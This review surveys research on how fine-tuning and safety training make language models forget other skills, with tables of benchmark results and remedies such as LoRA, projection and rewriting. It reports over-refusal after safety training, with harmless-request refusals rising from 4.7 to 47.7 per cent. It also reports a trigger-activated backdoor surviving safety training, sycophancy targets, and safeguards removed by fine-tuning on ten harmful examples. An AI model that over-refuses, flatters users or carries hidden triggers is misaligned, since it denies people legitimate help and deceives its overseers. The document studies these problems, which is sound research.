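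Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only a model's correct answers gives the distribution closest to the original among those that are always correct. Training a model on its own earlier correct answers should therefore cause little forgetting. But when Chen and colleagues used this method to teach general knowledge to a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the model lost 34.6 points on other tasks. Its KL divergence from the original was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after reinforcement learning. The model may have memorised the few sampled answers to each question instead of learning the whole distribution. It forgot much less when the researchers generated new answers before each pass through the data, which takes less compute than doing so at every step.

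An experiment could settle the matter by training pairs of models to the same accuracy and the same KL divergence on the new task, one on its own current answers (on-policy data) and the other on fixed answers. Both should forget equally if KL divergence is what matters, but the first should forget less if on-policy data has a separate benefit. Shenfeld and colleagues ran a close version of this experiment, training a small network on the outputs of one that had already been through reinforcement learning, and found that the two forgot about equally. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, using answers saved from a reinforcement learning run for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting models gained marginally less on the new task and forgot only slightly more than those trained by reinforcement learning. Neither group designed its comparison to match the models' KL divergence,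 however, so the two explanations remain hard to separate.

### Results from 2026

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect of the data's source more carefully. They trained small student models to match a larger teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. Either the student or the teacher generated the text, and the rest of the training stayed the same. At a low learning rate, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The source of the text made little difference to forgetting.

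With one of their two training objectives, the low learning rate also did not reduce accuracy on the new tasks, which stayed between 71 and 73 per cent, so the forgetting at the high rate was incidental. Chen and colleagues had found that a low learning rate reduced forgetting but kept ordinary supervised fine-tuning from reaching the same performance on the new task. The difference may arise because the teacher's full probabilities contain more information than a single written answer. Learning rate alone cannot explain the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, because they tried several rates for each method.

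Reinforcement learning does not always prevent forgetting. Luo and colleagues point out that some earlier studies used datasets two to seven years older than the model, so its pre-training data may have included similar material. They trained image-and-text models on a sequence of five newer tasks, including navigation and financial charts, and found that reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), by contrast, reports little forgetting in robot models trained by reinforcement learning on one task after another, and much more in those trained by supervised fine-tuning. The results may differ because the robot tasks were more alike.

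Luo and colleagues also explain why KL divergence on the new task can mislead. In the tiny model, changing the second weight has no effect on the new task, whose second input is zero, but it ruins the old one. A measure based only on the new task would detect no change. They prove a limit that uses the old task instead:

loss on the old task ≤ B × √(H × KL / 2)

Here B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and KL is the average divergence per token on the old task. If B is 1, H is 100 and KL is 0.0002, the old task can lose at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Measuring KL on the new task instead is reliable only when the new task resembles the old one. This may be why *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that higher KL went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less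 forgetting on another. Each correlation used only six results.

Avoiding forgetting can also slow learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the two methods on science questions and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

### How much released models lose and gain

Average scores can hide forgetting. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training may have lost 10 correct answers and gained 10 others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts each question separately in nearly 30 comparisons of models before and after a stage of training.

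They also corrected for lucky guesses. On a test with four options, a model that scores 70 per cent gets 30 per cent wrong, which suggests that it guessed another 10 per cent correctly. If it also gets 30 per cent wrong after training, chance alone would turn about 3 per cent of all answers from right to wrong. A measured loss of 10 per cent would then count as 7. These are some of the corrected averages:

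| Model | Stage of training | Answers lost | Answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7 billion weights | Following instructions | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 32 billion | Following instructions | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | More pre-training, mainly on code | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | Reasoning, with reinforcement learning | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| R1 Distill Qwen, 32 billion | Reasoning, from another model's answers | 6.0% | 10.0% |
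| OpenMath2, 8 billion | Mathematics | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Most losses were low to moderate, and many models gained more than they lost. But results differed greatly between subjects, which the overall figures don't show. QwQ gained 22.5 per cent of answers in mathematics and lost 1.5 per cent, but on questions about sports and films it gained 2.9 per cent and lost 15.7 per cent. For a developer who cares about both subjects, the gain in mathematics does not make up for the loss in sports and films.

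QwQ and R1 Distill Qwen started from the same base model and forgot similar amounts, although only QwQ was trained with reinforcement learning. Harmon and colleagues also saw similar behaviour from the two methods overall. The companies used different data and amounts of training, so these results don't refute the controlled experiments, but they do suggest that other choices can matter as much as the method.

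Larger models usually forgot somewhat less in these comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues saw no such improvement when they used supervised fine-tuning to teach chemistry to models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. The larger models started with better general skills, but the trade-off between old and new skills stayed the same.

### Erased and suppressed skills

A model that gets a question wrong after training may still know the answer but respond in an unsuitable way. Harmon and colleagues found that a coding model might answer a question about American presidents with a block of code, which made the answer hard for the marking program to find.

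One way to test whether training erased an old skill or suppressed it is to put a few solved examples in the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, so if the skill returns, training had mostly suppressed it. When Harmon and colleagues tested the coding models with an ordinary chat prompt, the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal. With solved examples, the loss was much smaller, and for the model with 7 billion weights it was 7.6 per cent, the figure in the table. Part of the apparent forgetting was therefore a measurement error. The remaining 7.6 per cent may also include suppressed knowledge, because a different prompt might recover more.

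Brief retraining is a stronger test, but it needs a comparison with a model that never had the skill. If the tested model recovers the skill after 100 examples and the comparison model needs 10,000 to learn it, most of the skill must have survived. If both need 10,000, the earlier training probably erased it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which resisted relearning dangerous biology, behaved more like the second case.

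Shenfeld and colleagues also compared models' internal representations before and after training. They gave the models random Wikipedia paragraphs and checked whether the models still represented the same paragraphs as similar to each other. On a scale where 1 means no change, models scored 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, though both methods reached about the same accuracy on the new task. Supervised fine-tuning had therefore changed much more than the format of the answers. But a changed representation can still contain the old knowledge, and in the small network these changes predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did.

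Chen and colleagues report a loss of chat ability that may be largely suppression rather than erasure. Before training, the Llama model with 8 billion weights won 41.6 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 in a test of chat answers. After supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic puzzles it won none, while after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles it won 42.0 per cent. A model that had lost some of its knowledge would probably still win occasionally, so a fall to zero suggests it had stopped answering in a conversational style. Testing the model with a few solved examples in the prompt, or after brief retraining on ordinary conversations, would show how much of the old ability remained.

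## What safety training costs language models in other skills

Safety training usually comes after a model has learned most of its skills, so it can cause forgetting like any other new training. OpenAI saw this in 2022, when training InstructGPT from human feedback lowered its scores on some public language benchmarks. Canale recounts that OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by mixing in updates from the original pre-training, a form of rehearsal. Anthropic found in the same year that only its smaller models lost accuracy on average.

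Lin and colleagues (2023) measured how much models forget as they gain reward. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, they found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Averaging each weight's values from before and after the training gave the best balance between reward and forgetting. In the two-weight model that illustrated forgetting, training moved the weights from (1, 1) to (3, 1). The average, (2, 1), halves the error on the old task but misses the new target by 1. Some loss usually remains after averaging.

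### Whether the remedies keep the safety

A remedy that recovers old skills by undoing the safety training has not reduced the tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* compares several remedies on two small chat models, each trained on 10,000 safety examples. The training began with supervised fine-tuning and continued with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. These are the scores, in per cent, on a test of harmful requests and a test of following instructions:

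| Training | Llama 8B, safety | Llama 8B, instructions | Qwen 7B, safety | Qwen 7B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 67.3 | 44.8 | 64.3 |
| Safety training alone | 99.9 | 43.3 | 95.5 | 51.9 |
| With averaged weights | 83.3 | 62.1 | 73.4 | 60.4 |
| With general examples mixed in | 75.7 | 59.2 | 73.2 | 56.9 |
| With projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 97.1 | 64.0 |

Averaging and mixing recovered much of the lost skill but lost much of the safety. The last row shows the paper's own method, projection, which regularly uses a few hundred general examples to work out which weight changes would affect general skills, and removes those changes from each safety update. For example, if a safety update would change two weights by −2 and 1, and the general skill depends only on the first weight, projection keeps only the change to the second. The protection is exact only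 for very small updates and for skills that the examples represent.

On Qwen, projection removed almost all of the loss in following instructions, and the safety score was slightly higher than with safety training alone. But the score on a general knowledge test fell from 73.5 to 70.6 per cent, compared with 72.1 per cent after safety training alone. On Llama, projection recovered 14 of the 24 points lost in following instructions. Safety also fell there, from 59.4 to 45.8 per cent on a second test based on real users' conversations, so part of Llama's recovery may come from weaker safety training.

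Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, changed the training data instead of the updates. They used DPO to train the same Llama model on Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness comparisons, and its average score on five general benchmarks fell by 5.4 points. The drop was only 0.9 points when they trained on a selected 5 per cent of the comparisons. Their selection method avoids pairs in which the model already strongly favours one answer, pairs whose answers differ greatly in length, and text that resembles general training data.

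However, training on a random 5 per cent of the data reduced the loss to 1.1 points, so most of the improvement came from using less data. Careful selection mattered more for alignment, which Kim and colleagues measured by how often the model gave a higher probability to the answer people preferred. This rose by 10.8 points with the selected data, 7.0 with the random data and 8.7 with all the data. But the best result was only 56 per cent, and the measure does not show how the model responds to a harmful request.

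### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety training damages this skill. Their main model was s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model that other researchers had trained on examples of reasoning. They fine-tuned all its weights on 1,000 safety examples for five passes through the data.

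They tried two kinds of example. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain includes long chains of thought. The table shows average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer:

| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
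| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal made the model very safe but worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Training on SafeChain reduced accuracy by only 7.1 points, compared with 30.9 for DirectRefusal, but the model still answered almost a third of the questions harmfully. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the difference in lost accuracy comes from the form of the data and how much from the amount of safety gained.

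Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off between safety and reasoning as seemingly "unavoidable", but only when a model is trained first on reasoning and then on safety. The reasoning training had raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 per cent. Each stage weakened what the model had learned earlier, as one would expect from forgetting. The experiment did not test other orders or training on both goals together.

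Safety training can weaken a model's reasoning without making it safer. Fine-tuning LIMO, another reasoning model, on SafeChain lowered its accuracy on a science test from 49.5 to 41.4 per cent, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. The fine-tuning itself, rather than any gain in safety, must have caused the loss. Training a model on 1,000 harmless questions with reasoning as short as DirectRefusal's would show how much of the loss under DirectRefusal comes from teaching the model to cut its reasoning short.

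### Changing fewer weights or using more familiar text

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) kept the DirectRefusal data but limited how the weights could change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and adds a simple correction to them. A table of weights with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million numbers, but the simplest correction, of rank 1, is one column multiplied by one row, so it needs only 2,000 numbers.

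In models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, rank-1 corrections gave about the same safety as full fine-tuning and kept reasoning close to its original level. Accuracy fell slightly on some tests and rose on others. Most of the reasoning loss under full fine-tuning was therefore incidental, since both methods used much the same refusal data and achieved similar safety. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

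They also found that LoRA did not help with an ordinary chat model. Their explanation is that reasoning depends on many independent directions in the weights, so it can tolerate a few unnecessary changes, whereas following instructions depends on fewer. Similarly, in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, the Llama model followed instructions 57.1 per cent of the time after supervised fine-tuning on safety data with full updates, but only 51.2 per cent with LoRA.

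Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that unfamiliar text was the main problem, as Huang and colleagues had also conjectured. Safety examples often come from a different model, so imitating them pulls the target model away from its own way of reasoning. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, they had the target model rewrite each example in its own words before training. This brings the examples closer to on-policy data (text the model generates itself), which also reduces forgetting in other kinds of training.

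Their main model, s1.1-7B, began with 57.8 per cent average accuracy on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers 38.3 per cent of the time on three safety tests. These are its scores after training on three collections of safety examples:

| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
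| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

The R1-ACT row is the clearest comparison because the safety scores are equal. Rewriting reduced the loss of reasoning from 36.7 to 15.5 points, so more than half of it was avoidable. With DirectRefusal, the loss shrank from 39.3 to 9.1 points, but the model became less resistant to jailbreaks. The same happened in a 32-billion-parameter model, where the loss fell from 21.4 to 8.3 points while safety on the jailbreak test fell from 91.6 to 82.0 per cent.

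Xie and colleagues also combined rewritten text with a form of LoRA. The 7-billion-weight model then scored 59.2 per cent for reasoning and 98.7 per cent for safety, with no measured loss. This shows that such a result is possible for that model on those tests, but not which change was responsible, because the run also used a lower learning rate. With the original text, the same settings left safety at 38.3 per cent, so the model had barely learned to refuse.

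These small changes may be enough because the models can already recognise many harmful requests. Training on only ten DirectRefusal examples raised the safety score of s1.1-7B from 38.3 to 89.3 per cent. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes reasoning models that were much safer when they answered without a chain of thought. Its method trains a model to make the safety decision before it starts reasoning, and the paper reports that the trained model reasons about as well as the original.

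### Training on safety and reasoning together

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) dropped the separate safety stage. After a short warm-up on 100 safety examples, it used reinforcement learning on harmful requests, mathematics, programming and general questions together. Another language model graded responses to harmful requests on whether the reasoning assessed the danger, whether the reasoning and answer were free of harmful content and consistent with each other, and whether the answer offered useful advice. The method used a form of projection to remove part of a safety update, but only when that update conflicted with the one for reasoning.

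| Model size | General skills before | General skills after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 45.9% | 47.4% | 31.0% | 82.7% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 64.8% | 44.0% | 92.8% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 94.3% |

The averages barely changed, but the 7-billion-weight model's score on one programming test fell from 39.8 to 33.7 per cent. The projection helped only a little on that test, since the score fell to 32.5 per cent without it. Sun and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total loss that shrinks as the updates become smaller. The limit is about half as high if every update is half as large and training takes twice as many steps. But it applies to the reasoning objective used in training, not to every benchmark.

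The comparison also lacks a matched baseline, because the safety training included mathematics and programming, and the original models did not receive this extra training. Sun and colleagues count any improvement over the original model as zero tax, so their definition cannot detect a loss that the extra training hides.

Tests of mathematics and programming also do not measure over-refusal, which can make a model less useful even if it keeps its reasoning skills. The 7-billion-weight model refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests before the training and 47.7 per cent afterwards. The rate rose only to 22.3 per cent if the training also rewarded useful answers to harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Xie and colleagues found a similar problem with DirectRefusal. s1.1-7B complied with all the harmless prompts in XSTest before training on the original examples, but with only 49.8 per cent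 afterwards.

### Whether alignment gets harder as models grow

In an October 2026 study, Canale estimated how the effort of aligning a model grows with its size. He calls this effort the alignment burden and measures it in training examples or computation. He preregistered the study, publishing the targets, methods and decision rules before he saw the results.

In the main experiment, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models until their rate of unsafe answers met the target at two checks in a row. Their scores on a general knowledge test also had to stay within 2 points of where they started. The exponent α here describes how the computation needed grows with model size. Each example takes computation in proportion to the model's size, so α would be 1 if every model needed the same number of examples. With α at 0.48, a model ten times larger needs about three times the computation but only 30 per cent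 as many examples.

| Risk | Target | α | Range after allowing for several tests | Growth relative to model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | At most 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Slower |
| Risky attitudes | At most 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Slower |
| Sycophancy | At most 55% agreement with the user | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Hidden behaviour, trigger known | At most 10% | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
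| Hidden behaviour, trigger unknown | At most 10% | No estimate | No estimate | Undetermined |

The hidden behaviour was a hostile reply that Canale had trained the models to give whenever a prompt contained a trigger. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size. When the trigger was left out, the behaviour remained after 4,096 examples in four of the five models. For sycophancy, the largest model needed unusually many examples in its only planned run. Two further runs lowered α to 0.83, but the range still included 1.

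The favourable results are uncertain, partly because larger models gave fewer false answers to begin with and so had less to correct. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, α for false answers rose to 0.57 and the result became undetermined. A repeat on Qwen3 models gave α below 1 for both false answers and risky attitudes, but the result for attitudes depended on the smallest model.

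Canale also reanalysed published data on adversarial training of text classifiers with up to 2.6 billion weights. The computation needed to get the success rate of attacks on a spam filter below 10 per cent grew as model size to the power of 0.60, again more slowly than model size itself.

The burden differs from the alignment tax because the study limits the loss of general knowledge and measures the effort needed to meet its targets within that limit. The limit mattered for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which lost ability during training and met the targets within the limit in only one of six runs on false answers and risky attitudes.

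### From small open models to frontier models

Experiments on small open models can disprove general claims and identify causes. They show that teaching a model to refuse does not inevitably cause a large loss of reasoning, because several methods avoid most of it. They also show that the loss depends on the text and number of the safety examples and on how the weights change.

These experiments cannot show how much skill a frontier model loses. Most of them used models with at most 32 billion weights, and Canale's largest had 72 billion. Sun and colleagues applied their method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. Safe answers on one test rose from 94.6 to 98.8 per cent, while the general knowledge score fell from 86.6 to 85.3 per cent. The small loss is encouraging, but a single test of knowledge is weak evidence of how the model would do at mathematics, programming or long tasks. The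 training process also matters, because adding 1,000 refusals to a finished model may do more damage than including safety throughout a much longer training process.

The tests also cover a narrow part of safety. Most measure whether a model refuses openly harmful requests, a behavior that ten examples can largely teach. Such training may be just as easy to reverse. Canale cites an experiment in which ten harmful examples removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that finding a few components responsible for refusal in one model does not show that safety as a whole is a separate filter, or that other models work the same way. Making a model resist determined attackers, or report its work honestly during long tasks, could weaken its other skills much more or much less than teaching it to refuse.

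A developer would need a matched baseline model without safety training to measure how much that training weakens a frontier model's other skills. Yuan and colleagues' controlled comparison at OpenAI lacks one because both of its models had safety training.
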